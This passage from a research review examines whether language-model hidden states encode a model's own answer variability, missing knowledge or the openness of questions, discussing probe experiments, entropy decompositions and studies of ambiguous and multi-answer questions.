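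The model that always answers "blue" is the most informative case. As with the model that nearly always names Dickens as its Victorian novelist, the decoded entropy should be low if the signal is about the model and high if it is about the world, provided the probe has not learned the habit from similar questions in training. Low entropy would still be ambiguous, because the state might represent which reply is likely in a conversation with this assistant without representing the assistant as the model itself.

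### Four tests

The simplest way to look for information specific to a model is to compare two probes that predict how much that model's answers vary. An own-state probe uses the model's own hidden states, and a peer-state probe uses another model's hidden states on the same questions. If the own-state probe predicts better, that would count against the question-feature explanation, because both models receive the same question. It would not by itself support the self-directed reading, because the two models may know different things, and a model's estimate of which towns are plausible would reflect its own gaps in knowledge. The comparison is most informative between models that know nearly the same facts but differ in how consistently they answer.

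When a model keeps giving the same answer to a question with many right answers, the probe's prediction can show whether it tracks the model's own variation or the range of right answers. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples, can create such cases deliberately. Developers could train a model that names many colours to name only blue, while checking that it still accepts the others as colours. They would then apply the old probe without retraining it, since a new probe could learn the new labels. The training must be able to change the layers before the point where the probe reads, because otherwise the hidden state there will stay the same whatever it represents.

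Sampling temperature doesn't affect the hidden states at the end of the prompt, so under all three explanations, the value decoded there won't change with it. At most, those states could represent the distribution at some standard temperature. Stating the temperature in the prompt makes the test more useful, because a model that represented its own sampling could take it into account, while the number of colours in the world would stay the same. A control prompt should mention an equally unusual number unrelated to sampling, in case the probe responds only to the wording.

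| Test | Self-directed reading | World-directed reading | Question-feature explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's states | Predict less well than the model's own states, even if both models know the same facts | Predict about as well if both models know the same facts, and less well if they don't | Predict about as well |
| Questions with many right answers | Decoded entropy is low if the model always gives the same answer | Decoded entropy is high, whatever the model answers | Decoded entropy depends on the type of question, whatever the model answers |
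| Fine-tuning that changes only the outputs | Decoded entropy moves with the new outputs | No change | No change |
| A change of temperature | No change before the answer begins, unless the prompt states the temperature | No change, even if the prompt states the temperature | No change, apart from any effect of the prompt's wording |

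## A small model's states that predict a larger model's uncertainty

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues trained probes on a smaller language model's hidden states to predict where a larger model would be confident about the next token. They used the larger model's output distribution as a stand-in for the distribution of continuations in text. They kept the spread of the smaller model's own distribution nearly constant while the larger model's varied, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

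### Missing knowledge and open-ended text

The prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one right continuation, Sweden, so a model that splits its probability between Sweden and Norway is missing knowledge. The prompt "Vänern is" can continue in many ways, so even a model with complete information about the lake would spread its probability over many tokens. Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from open-ended text aleatoric. Both can produce the same entropy in a model's next-token probabilities, so entropy alone does not show which kind is present.

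Nobody knows the true probabilities of continuations in ordinary text, but larger models generally approximate them better. If the small model is uncertain about the next token and the larger one is confident, Ahdritz and colleagues attribute the small model's uncertainty to missing knowledge. In a passage about Robert Oppenheimer, for instance, the top candidates of LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, for his supervisor's first name were Max, Arnold and Albert. Its entropy there differed by more than 2 bits from that of LLaMA 30B. (One bit is 0.69 nats.)

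If both models are uncertain, the researchers call the token "aleatoric-like". They chose this loose name because the class includes facts that neither model knows. One of their examples stops partway through the date of Anastas Ngjela's death. Only one continuation is correct, but the larger model was unsure of the next digit, so the token counts as aleatoric-like.

Models of one family also share training data, so they have many of the same gaps in knowledge. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares a model's answers with those of several models from different families, rather than relying on a single reference.

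### Labels and controls

The researchers ran both models over existing text and computed each one's entropy at every token. They then built the training and test sets in three steps:

1. Keep only the tokens where the small model's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits, which is as spread out as a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens.
2. Label a token "epistemic-like" if the larger model's entropy is below 0.2 bits, and "aleatoric-like" if it is within 0.1 bits of the small model's. Discard all others.
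3. For each possible preceding token, discard examples at random from the more common class until the two classes are about equal.

The restriction to a narrow band is the most important control. Over all text, the two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could predict the larger model's uncertainty from the smaller model's alone. Within the band, the best threshold on LLaMA 7B's own entropy has an AUROC of 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

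The third step removes cues from the preceding token, such as a full stop, after which any model tends to be uncertain. If "of" comes before 300 tokens of one class and 100 of the other, this step discards each of the 300 with a probability of two thirds. That leaves about 100 of each class, so "of" no longer helps to predict the class. A probe that read only the preceding token's vector, before any layer had processed it, also scored 0.54.

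For LLaMA, the text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. If the larger model had memorised a passage, it would be confident for a reason that a probe on the smaller model probably couldn't detect.

### How well the probes predict

These are the AUROCs of linear probes on a middle layer of the small model. The researchers trained every probe on Wikipedia and tested it on other kinds of text without further training. Pythia is a family of open research models.

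| Small model | Larger model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Other methods came nowhere near the LLaMA probes' scores on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning the small model's final layer to imitate the larger model, then using its entropy, gave 0.63 and 0.66 for the two LLaMA pairs. In the conference version of the paper, Ahdritz and colleagues add a comparison with 14 fine-tuned copies of the small model, which reached 0.71 and 0.68. (The main table has 0.64 and 0.60, which appear to be the accuracies.)

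The task is easier than in practice because the second step removes all the intermediate cases. The linear probe for the 7B and 65B pair scored 0.83 with a single cutoff at 1 bit and no gap. The researchers also trained probes to predict the larger model's entropy on tokens in their natural proportions. The linear probe's mean squared error was 0.37, barely better than the 0.39 from using the small model's entropy as the prediction. A nonlinear probe reached 0.29, but it found only 14 percent of the tokens where the larger model's entropy was below 1 bit. The small model's states do carry some information about the larger model's entropy, but these probes would miss most of the cases they are meant to catch.

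They also cannot catch confident mistakes, since they apply only where the small model is uncertain. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, also from 2026, handles such cases by running a second model over the first one's answer and measuring how low a probability it assigns to the tokens. This method requires a second model for every answer, whereas the probe requires one only for training.

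### More than the model's own spread

Within the band, the small model's entropy is nearly the same for both classes, but its hidden states separate them well. The states therefore carry information beyond the spread of the model's next-token probabilities. A probe for sampling variability might also use this information.

However, the small model's output distribution identifies the candidate tokens as well as the spread of their probabilities. If the top candidates are Sweden, Norway and Finland, a probe could use them to detect that the next word should be a country and that only one country is right. The probe would then be relying on information already in the output distribution. A classifier trained on the full list of next-token probabilities would test this, but the paper's baselines use only the entropy.

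Comparing layers gives some indirect evidence against this possibility. A probe that relied on the finished list of candidates should do best at the last layer, where that list is most directly available. For the 7B and 65B pair, the linear probe did better from the middle layer (0.93) than from the last (0.88). The gap was wider on European Parliament text (0.81 against 0.69).

Another result fits the world-directed reading. A linear probe trained on labels from LLaMA 30B scored 0.87 when tested on labels from LLaMA 65B, almost the same as the 0.88 of a probe trained on 65B's labels (both from the last layer). The first probe had evidently not learned quirks specific to the 30B model. Both larger models approximate the same text, so the simplest explanation is that the small model's state indicates how open that text is.

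*R2R* (2025) uses a similar prediction to decide when a small model needs help from a larger one. At each step, a small network receives the small model's last hidden state, its 100 highest scores and the token it has just predicted, and estimates whether that token departs from the larger model's line of reasoning. This design is sensible for a practical system, but it can't show whether the hidden state improves the estimate beyond what the scores provide.

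### Is it only the kind of text?

The tokens on which the larger model was much more confident tended to be dates, names and technical terms. The probe might therefore detect only that a name or a date comes next. Balancing the preceding token does not prevent this, because "the country of" and "a group of" end in the same word but have very different continuations.

The probes' transfer to computer code counts against the crudest version of this objection, since the stock phrases of Wikipedia biographies don't help with code. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that the models may "natively encode" epistemic uncertainty, though they admit they aren't sure what is going on. But their claim that the probes do nearly as well on other text is somewhat overstated, given the fall from 0.94 to 0.79 on European Parliament text.

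Two of their additional experiments make shallow cues look more important. Probes on the first layer of Pythia 1.4B, where the model has done very little processing, could already distinguish the classes. The researchers also tested a version of that model saved after 9,000 of its 143,000 training steps. A linear probe on its last layer scored 0.91 on Wikipedia, higher than the 0.86 for the finished model, but it scored lower than the finished model on code (0.57 against 0.75) and Stack Exchange (0.69 against 0.80). The test tokens differ somewhat between the two versions, because the small model's entropy determines which ones qualify. So a high score on Wikipedia doesn't require a well-trained model, and transfer is better evidence that the states contain something more general.

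The objection also overlaps with the world-directed reading, because recognising that a sentence needs the name of a country is part of working out how many continuations are plausible. The two can be distinguished only among blanks of the same form. If the test included only dates of death, detecting that a date was needed would not help predict which dates the larger model knew, but a state that indicated how well known each person was still could.

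Ahdritz and colleagues tried to use Wikidata, a database of facts, to label prompts by whether they have one right answer, such as "Stockholm is located in", or many, such as "Sweden is home to". This would have been a cleaner test because the labels would not depend on a larger model. They gave up because they could not write enough varied prompts or get the models to respond as expected.

The LLaMA and Pythia models are from 2023. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) used six current models of 8 to 31 billion parameters and controlled the wording more strictly. Its probes predict whether a question can be answered from the information given, which is related to open-endedness but not the same. Some of its maths problems come in nearly identical pairs in which only one problem can be solved. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.24 on these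 and 0.48 on similar pairs of text passages, no better than guessing. The hidden-state probes did far better, so vocabulary alone can't explain their results. But on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it, the word classifier scored 0.94.

### A test without a larger model

Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a method that needs no training and uses the larger model only to check the results. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt. If an earlier document in the prompt contains "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", a model that treats the sentence as having one correct ending should repeat "Sweden". If the document contains "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", there is less reason to repeat "landscapes", because other words would still fit.

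The program adds each of the model's most likely next tokens to the prompt as a hint. It puts this text before a fresh copy of the prompt, separated by a new-document marker, and computes the entropy of the model's new prediction. The score is the lowest entropy across the hints, and a large fall from the original entropy suggests that the model lacks knowledge. In the researchers' example, the model first gives Sweden and Norway probabilities of 0.4 each and Europe 0.2, for an entropy of 1.52 bits. After the hint "Sweden", the probabilities become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 0.57 bits.

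With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71, depending on the larger model and the entropy band, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's original entropy. With LLaMA 30B as the small model, it was only 0.61. The method failed on Pythia models, scoring 0.53 and 0.54, because they tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt. Removing the document marker, which should matter little, lowered one score from 0.68 to 0.56. Using random tokens as hints still gave 0.61, so some of the effect depends little on whether the hint is a plausible answer.

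A toy experiment shows that a transformer can at least learn to copy selectively. The researchers trained a small model on questions whose first digit indicated whether the answer was fixed or drawn at random each time, a cue that real text lacks. The model followed hints for the fixed questions, even when the hints were wrong, and ignored them for the random ones.

The in-context test predicts less well than the probe, but it comes closer to showing that the model uses the information, because the model's copying depends on the kind of uncertainty. There is no evidence yet that links this copying to the direction the probe finds. The rule "copy if there is only one answer" is also about the question, like the rule of hedging when many answers fit.

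In-context behaviour may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly either. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) replaced some answers in a toy model's prompt with random numbers. Both uncertainty estimates rose with the amount of noise, although the noise might be expected to raise mainly the epistemic estimate, because it makes the task harder to infer.

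### One signal or two

The experiment does not establish that the small model has separate signals for missing knowledge and open-ended text. Because the band fixes the model's total uncertainty, a token with more of one kind must have less of the other, so a single signal for open-endedness would be enough to separate the classes. Showing that there are two signals would require examples in which the two kinds of uncertainty vary independently, including open-ended text about something the model doesn't know.

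Kamiński and colleagues tested whether newer models represent different kinds of unanswerability along separate directions. Probes trained on one set of unanswerable questions scored about 0.995 on that set but only 0.46 to 0.57 on the paired maths problems, which suggested separate representations. But after the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that word frequencies could predict, the score on the maths problems rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models. They conclude that the question is unresolved.

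Other work shows that each kind of uncertainty can be decoded from a model or built into it. In *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a linear probe separates clear medical questions from ambiguous ones. The model in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) is designed to keep the two kinds apart, and its aleatoric estimate has a correlation of 0.78 with disagreement among human annotators. Because it was designed for this purpose, the result is only weak evidence about ordinary language models. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) makes a model forget things it knew and trains a probe on the result. This could supply examples of missing knowledge without relying on a larger model to identify them.

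If both signals exist, the one for open-endedness would support the world-directed reading more strongly, because it concerns the text. A signal for missing knowledge concerns the gap between the text and what this model has learned, so it is at least partly about the model, unless it only reflects that a name is rare. It would be more reasonable to conclude that both kinds of information are present and that a probe for semantic entropy can use whichever predicts its labels. On trivia questions, which mostly have one right answer, the probe must rely mainly on missing knowledge or something correlated with it. Such a probe may be of little use on other questions, and Tomov and colleagues report that probes for epistemic uncertainty fail when several answers are valid.

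## Questions with more than one right answer

A model that gives many different answers to a question with one right answer must often be wrong, but varied answers may be what a well-informed model should give when several are right. Tomov and colleagues worked out how this difference affects measures of uncertainty, then tested such measures, including hidden-state probes, on about 3,000 questions from datasets where questions can have several right answers.

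### Dividing a model's uncertainty in two

Their starting point is the cross-entropy between p* and p, which is the average loss, −ln p(y), that a model would have if the right answers y came up in the proportions p*. Like the loss in training on text, it splits into an entropy and a divergence:

−Σ p*(y) ln p(y) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p), summed over y

The first term is the entropy of the right answers, which Tomov and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty. No model can reduce it, because it depends only on the question. The second term is the divergence of p from p*, which they call epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when the model gives every answer in the right proportion. Semantic entropy measures H(p), the entropy of the model's own answers, so it estimates neither term.

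Take the question about a princess in *Frozen* again, where p* is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. H(p*) is 0.63 nats whatever a model answers. Three models might respond like this:

| The model's answers | Entropy of p | Divergence of p from p* | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa 67%, Anna 33% | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Elsa 99%, Anna 1% | 0.06 | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Elsa 33%, Anna 67% | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.87 |

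The first model could not do better, yet its entropy is close to the maximum for two answers. The second has almost no entropy and the largest divergence. The third has the same entropy as the first, but its proportions are reversed.

The second model also shows that "epistemic" is a slightly misleading name for the divergence. This model never gives a wrong answer, and it may encode the fact that Anna is also a princess. Its divergence is large because it gives correct answers in the wrong proportions, which can happen even when no knowledge is missing.

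### Why entropy tracks error when one answer is right

If only one answer is right, H(p*) is zero and the divergence is −ln p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees a substantial divergence, because no single answer can have much of the probability when it is spread widely. With ten possible answers and an entropy of 1.5 nats, for example, the most likely answer has a probability of at most 0.62, so the divergence is at least 0.48 nats even if that answer is right.

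Low entropy gives no such guarantee, since a model can be confident and wrong. But each confident error adds a lot to the loss, so a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. An entropy below 0.2 nats means that one answer has a probability of about 0.95 or more. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.05, and the loss is at least 3.0. A model whose average loss is 0.3 can make such errors on no more than 10 percent of all questions. If its entropy is low on 80 percent of questions, its most probable answer must be right on at least 87 percent of those.

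Together, the two arguments explain why semantic entropy flags wrong answers to trivia questions fairly well. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that methods based on sampling measure only a model's consistency and miss the errors it repeats every time. In the example, however, such errors make up at most 13 percent of the low-entropy cases. This limitation matters most for models with a high average loss.

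### Why it can't do so in general

Neither argument works if several answers may be right, and Tomov and colleagues prove that no other function of p can reliably estimate the divergence. For any output distribution p over K answers, the divergence could be zero, but it could also be ln K or more. It is zero if p* equals p. It is at least ln K if the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under p, because that probability is at most 1/K. Anything computed from p alone has the same value in both cases.

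For example, a model might answer "Elsa" 67 percent of the time and "Anna" 33 percent. Its divergence from p* is zero if p* has those proportions, but would be 1.11 if Anna were the only princess in the film.

Combining several models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that, when asked for a component of the fire triangle, one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen". Their disagreement reaches its maximum of 1.10 nats, but their pooled answers match p* almost exactly.

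The proof is about what p can guarantee, so entropy may still be useful on a particular set of questions. If nearly all the questions have one right answer, high entropy indicates error. If they all have many equally good answers, the relationship reverses. Suppose five answers are equally right. A model that gives each a fifth of the time has an entropy of 1.61 and a divergence of zero, while a model that nearly always gives the same one has almost no entropy and a divergence of about 2. Entropy is hard to interpret when nobody knows in advance which kind of question a model will face.

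The proof also doesn't apply to hidden states, which determine p but carry other information about the question too. For example, the words "name one" suggest that several answers are right, and a probe could use that. Tomov and colleagues accept that their evidence for hidden states is only experimental.

### Estimating p* from Wikipedia

The experiments needed questions with a known p*. Tomov and colleagues built two sets, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553, from existing collections of questions with several answers. They estimated p* in four steps:

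1. A language model rewrites each question to ask for exactly one answer. "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" becomes "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
2. It picks out a keyword from the question, such as "fire triangle".
3. A search program finds the passages of English Wikipedia that contain both the keyword and a candidate answer, and a second language model checks whether each passage actually states the fact.
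4. The share of confirmed passages for each answer becomes its probability.

For the fire triangle, 31 passages supported heat, 32 supported fuel and 25 supported oxygen, which gives nearly equal probabilities and an entropy of 1.1. For *Frozen*, 188 passages supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna. The average entropy of p* is 1.11 for MAQA* and 0.64 for AmbigQA*.

One objection is that these counts measure how often people write about something. Elsa and Anna are equally good answers when someone asks for a princess, so it is unclear why a model should prefer one by two to one. Tomov and colleagues reply that a language model learns from text, so an ideal model would reproduce the proportions in its training data. But articles may mention a fact at a different rate than people give it as an answer. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach the co-occurrence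 proportions as their training data grows.

They checked whether the estimates are stable. Counts from two much larger collections of text, RedPajama and the Pile, gave similar proportions, and the main results hardly changed. But both collections include Wikipedia, which makes the agreement less reassuring, and agreement between corpora can't show that frequency in text is the right target. When they also treated each p* as uncertain, with more doubt where the counts were low, the uncertainty measures did even worse.

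A further problem with AmbigQA* is that its source questions can be read in more than one way, and clearer wording would often leave a single right answer. Tomov and colleagues say they are interested in questions that would have multiple right answers however they were worded, but only MAQA* was designed around such questions.

### How the probes and the other methods scored

Six models took part: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version and an instruct version, which has further training to follow instructions. The researchers drew 30 answers per question to estimate p, then computed its divergence from p*. They trained linear probes and small neural networks to predict this divergence from the hidden state at the last prompt token. The scores below are concordances. They give the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher predicted uncertainty also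 has the larger divergence, so 0.5 is guessing. Each range covers the six models, except that the ensemble pools three models at a time:

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

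Every method does much worse when questions have several right answers. TriviaQA serves here as the set with no ambiguity, although that is only roughly true. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) estimates that about 16 percent of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, based on labels from a language model.

When questions have more than one right answer, entropy is a worse guide to ignorance in larger models. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the score of semantic entropy rises with size from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but falls from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model often knows none of the right answers and guesses, so its high entropy indicates ignorance. A large model usually knows several right answers, and its answers vary for that reason.

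The instruct models give nearly the same answer every time on most questions, including those with several right answers, so their entropy is close to zero. Their average divergence is larger than that of the base models. The case of the model that always answers "blue", where p is narrow and p* is wide, evidently arises without anyone having to create it.

Tomov and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that hidden states contain nothing about the error beyond what p already reveals. They inferred this from the probes' low scores, but on MAQA* the linear probe beat semantic entropy in all six models, by 0.04 to 0.07. The probe had the advantage of training on similar questions, but its extra information can't have come from the entropy of p. It also had only about 300 training questions, far fewer than the number of values in a hidden state. When the researchers simplified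 the task to telling large divergences from small ones, the probes for the three base models scored between 0.64 and 0.71 on the two sets, which is still mediocre but well above chance.

### What the low scores leave open

The probes had to predict the divergence, not the entropy of p or of p*. Their failure is therefore very weak evidence about whether hidden states represent either the model's own output distribution or the range of right answers.

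A hidden state could contain both entropies exactly and still be of little use for predicting the divergence. The first and third models in the *Frozen* example have the same entropy of p and the same entropy of p*, but their divergences are 0 and 0.24. To predict the divergence, a probe also needs information about which answers are more probable under the model and whether the same answers are more probable under p*.

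The way the researchers measured divergence adds to the difficulty. A right answer that never appears among the 30 samples gets a probability of 0.01, because the formula breaks down at zero. Consider three models that each give the same answer every time:

| The model's only answer | Entropy of p | Divergence of p from p* |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa | 0 | 0.89 |
| Anna | 0 | 2.45 |
| Olaf (a snowman) | 0 | 3.97 |

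Elsa and Anna are both right answers, but the gap between them is about as large as that between Anna and a snowman. For an instruct model with very little entropy, the target therefore depends mostly on whether its one answer is right and how often Wikipedia mentions it. A linear probe may well be unable to recover that from a single hidden state.

Predicting a divergence is also hard for single tokens. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) trained linear probes to predict how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of a stronger model. It scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. For the largest model in each of four families, the probes' R² was 0.10, −0.08, −1.35 and −1.59. Predictions from the model's output entropy alone did better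 in every family, scoring 0.10 to 0.27, and predictions from the disagreement between similar models scored 0.27 to 0.54. Scores as low as −1.59 suggest that the probe learned false patterns from its roughly 1,150 training tokens, because a probe that found no information could still score about zero by predicting the average. Such scores therefore don't show that the information is missing.

A more informative experiment would train one probe to predict the entropy of p and another to predict the entropy of p* from the same hidden states, then compare them on questions where the two entropies differ. Tomov and colleagues already had the samples, estimates of p* and hidden states needed for this. With the instruct models, p is narrow and p* is wide on many questions, but the entropy of p is nearly always zero, which gives a probe little to learn from. The base models would be better for training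 because their answers vary more.

No published study seems to have trained both probes on the states of the model that gives the answers. In the closest study, *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) attached two small networks to a frozen DistilBERT, a language model that reads text but does not generate answers. They trained one network to predict ambiguity and the other to predict errors. The two outputs were almost uncorrelated, and the ambiguity output had a rank correlation with the entropy of p* of 0.45 on MAQA* and 0.42 on AmbigQA*.

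This result is useful mainly as a baseline. DistilBERT is a small model with limited factual knowledge, so much of the 0.45 probably comes from the wording and subject of the question. A probe on a large model's states would have to do clearly better before anyone could attribute its success to information that model has stored about the possible answers. The second network predicts errors, so the study includes nothing comparable to a probe for the entropy of a model's own answers.

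### Probes for unclear questions

Several groups have trained probes on a simpler label, whether a question is ambiguous. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, GPT-4o made clear medical questions vague by leaving out clinical details, replacing specific terms with general ones or adding mild contradictions. A linear probe at the last prompt token then classified each question as vague or original. Across four models and three sets of questions, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. Probes trained on only 64 questions also scored far higher than the sampling methods.

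Such near-perfect scores from so few examples are suspicious. GPT-4o rewrote every vague question from the same instructions, so these questions probably share a style that a probe could learn to recognise. The probes also did well on sets they had not been trained on, but GPT-4o had rewritten those too. The comparison doesn't include a classifier given only the words of each question, a control that Kamiński and colleagues used in their work on unanswerable questions.

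Questions that people actually asked are much harder to classify. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used AmbigQA, where human annotators decided which questions were ambiguous. One example is the question of which type of rock is most common in the Earth's crust, since the answer is granite on the continents but a different rock under the oceans. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes at the last token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.73 on a middle layer and 0.71 on the last layer, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, the probes were no better than semantic entropy, and every method scored below 0.6.

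*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) looks for the same kind of information in individual neurons. It trains linear probes on hidden states averaged over all of a question's tokens, then selects the neurons with the largest weights. It also steers these neurons to test whether a model will decline to answer instead of answering confidently.

Information about ambiguity also seems to be at least partly distinct from information about missing knowledge. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* compares two ways of training probes that are then used to predict whether a model's answers are correct. Probes trained on a model that had been made to lack knowledge improved on an ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings, while probes trained on ambiguity labels for 1,000 AmbigQA questions did so in 8. The results would probably be more similar if both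 kinds of training had taught the probes the same signal.

### Models that settle on one interpretation

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, found that models often don't give several answers to a question with several meanings, which helps explain why semantic entropy hardly detects ambiguous questions. They wrote 539 groups of three related questions, which human annotators checked and corrected. In each group, the first question has one right answer, the second has several, and the third leaves out so much that nobody could answer it without asking what it means.

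The five models tested rarely, if ever, asked for clarification. When a question was unclear, a model typically chose one interpretation and answered as if nothing were missing. Its answers could then be consistent, and measures of uncertainty were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Questions with several right answers instead raised measured uncertainty. If five answers are equally good and a model gives each a probability of 0.2, each has a loss of 1.61, and a method based on probabilities will treat it as doubtful.

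Both effects make it harder to decide which answers to reject. Goloburda and colleagues measured how much average answer quality improves when the most uncertain answers are rejected, on a scale from 0 for random rejection to 1 for ideal rejection. Averaged over the five models, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer, 0.43 on questions with several, and 0.44 on a mixture of clear and unclear questions. The models' stated confidence scored 0.61 on questions with one right answer, but only 0.26 on questions with several.

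An unclear question has many possible answers, depending on how it is interpreted, but the model's own answers may barely vary. The probes of Staliūnaitė and colleagues can partly detect this ambiguity, while semantic entropy can't. So hidden states contain some information about how open a question is that doesn't show in the spread of the model's answers. This fits the world-directed reading and the question-feature explanation better than the self-directed reading. But these probes learned from ambiguity labels, so the result doesn't show what a semantic entropy probe uses.

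Applying an existing semantic entropy probe to unclear questions would be a more direct test. If the model always interprets a question the same way, only the self-directed reading predicts a low score, as with the model that always answers "blue".

Such a test would have to distinguish the number of interpretations from the number of answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) proves that the entropy of the interpretations equals the entropy of the answers if every interpretation leads to exactly one answer and no two interpretations share an answer. Otherwise, either can be larger. "What is the tallest building in the world?" can mean height to the highest occupied floor or to the tip of the spire, but both readings may lead to the same building. If a question has four equally likely interpretations and two of them share an answer, the entropy of the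 interpretations is 1.39 and that of the answers is only 1.04. Conversely, a question with one clear meaning can get varied answers because the model doesn't know the right one.

Nahum and colleagues ask a model to list possible clarifications of a question, then group those with the same meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. The model doesn't have to answer the question. Averaged over three sets of questions, this method detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. The improvement is small, and ambiguity remains hard to detect from what a model writes.

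### Tests with exactly known probabilities

All these studies rely on estimates of p* or on labels that stand in for it. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this weakness by asking questions about invented worlds. In each world, a set of hidden factors determines an outcome, such as whether a journal accepts a paper. The model reads a memo that reveals some of the factors and omits others. Because the researchers chose how likely every combination of factors is, they can calculate the exact probability of each outcome by adding up the cases that fit the memo. Given one memo about a theoretical paper, for example, the probability of acceptance is 0.86.

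Because p* is known exactly, so is its entropy, which is 0.40 nats for this memo. If a model reported a probability of 0.95, its distribution would have an entropy of 0.20 nats and a divergence of 0.06 nats from p*. The researchers can also make outcomes less certain by hiding more of the factors. They gave each of 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes, and scored the reported probabilities by their divergence from the true ones. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest on the other two worlds, loan defaults and AI systems that leak secrets.

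Dai and colleagues studied only the probabilities that models report, but their memos would suit an experiment with probes. Experimenters could give an open-weight model the same memo under two instructions, one asking for the most likely outcome and the other for an outcome drawn at random according to its probability. The entropy of p* would be 0.40 in both cases, but the model's answers should hardly vary under the first instruction and should vary considerably under the second, provided the model can follow it. A probe that tracks the model's output distribution should give different predictions for the two prompts, while a probe that tracks the chances of acceptance should give the same one. Because the instructions differ in wording, the experimenters would have to train the probe on other prompts and try several phrasings of each instruction.

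## A model's own states compared with another model's

A classifier can often predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly without access to that model. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B's answers would be right from the output of sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which was given the questions. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions. A probe on Llama's hidden states has to beat such scores before its success is evidence of anything specific to Llama.

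### Shortcuts in the question

Some of these shortcuts come from the form of the question. Llama correctly answered 73 percent of the yes-no questions in Mintaka, a set of questions on subjects such as films and history, but only 40 percent of those with numerical answers. Others come from the subject, since a model may be good at geography and poor at sport. Incomplete answer keys create a third kind. In ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts, the only answer marked correct for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", so "mathematics" counts as an error. A probe can then learn to predict an error whenever a question is about somebody's field of work. The yes-no questions in BioASQ give semantic entropy probes a similar shortcut.

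Seo and colleagues subtract the AUROC of the question-only classifier from that of a probe on Llama's hidden states, and credit the difference to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. They did this for familiar subjects and for subjects missing from the training questions. The set called Explain asks for a longer explanation of a person, place or work:

| Test questions | Question alone | Hidden states | Difference |
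|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Explain, familiar subjects | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On familiar ParaRel subjects, a classifier given only the question achieves more than four fifths of the probe's margin over guessing. On new subjects both scores fall, but the question-only score falls further, so the hidden states seem to contain information that transfers better than shortcuts based on the question. With longer answers, the probe's score falls further than the question-only classifier's. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) also finds that probes on hidden states do well on familiar data but lose much of their advantage on other tasks.

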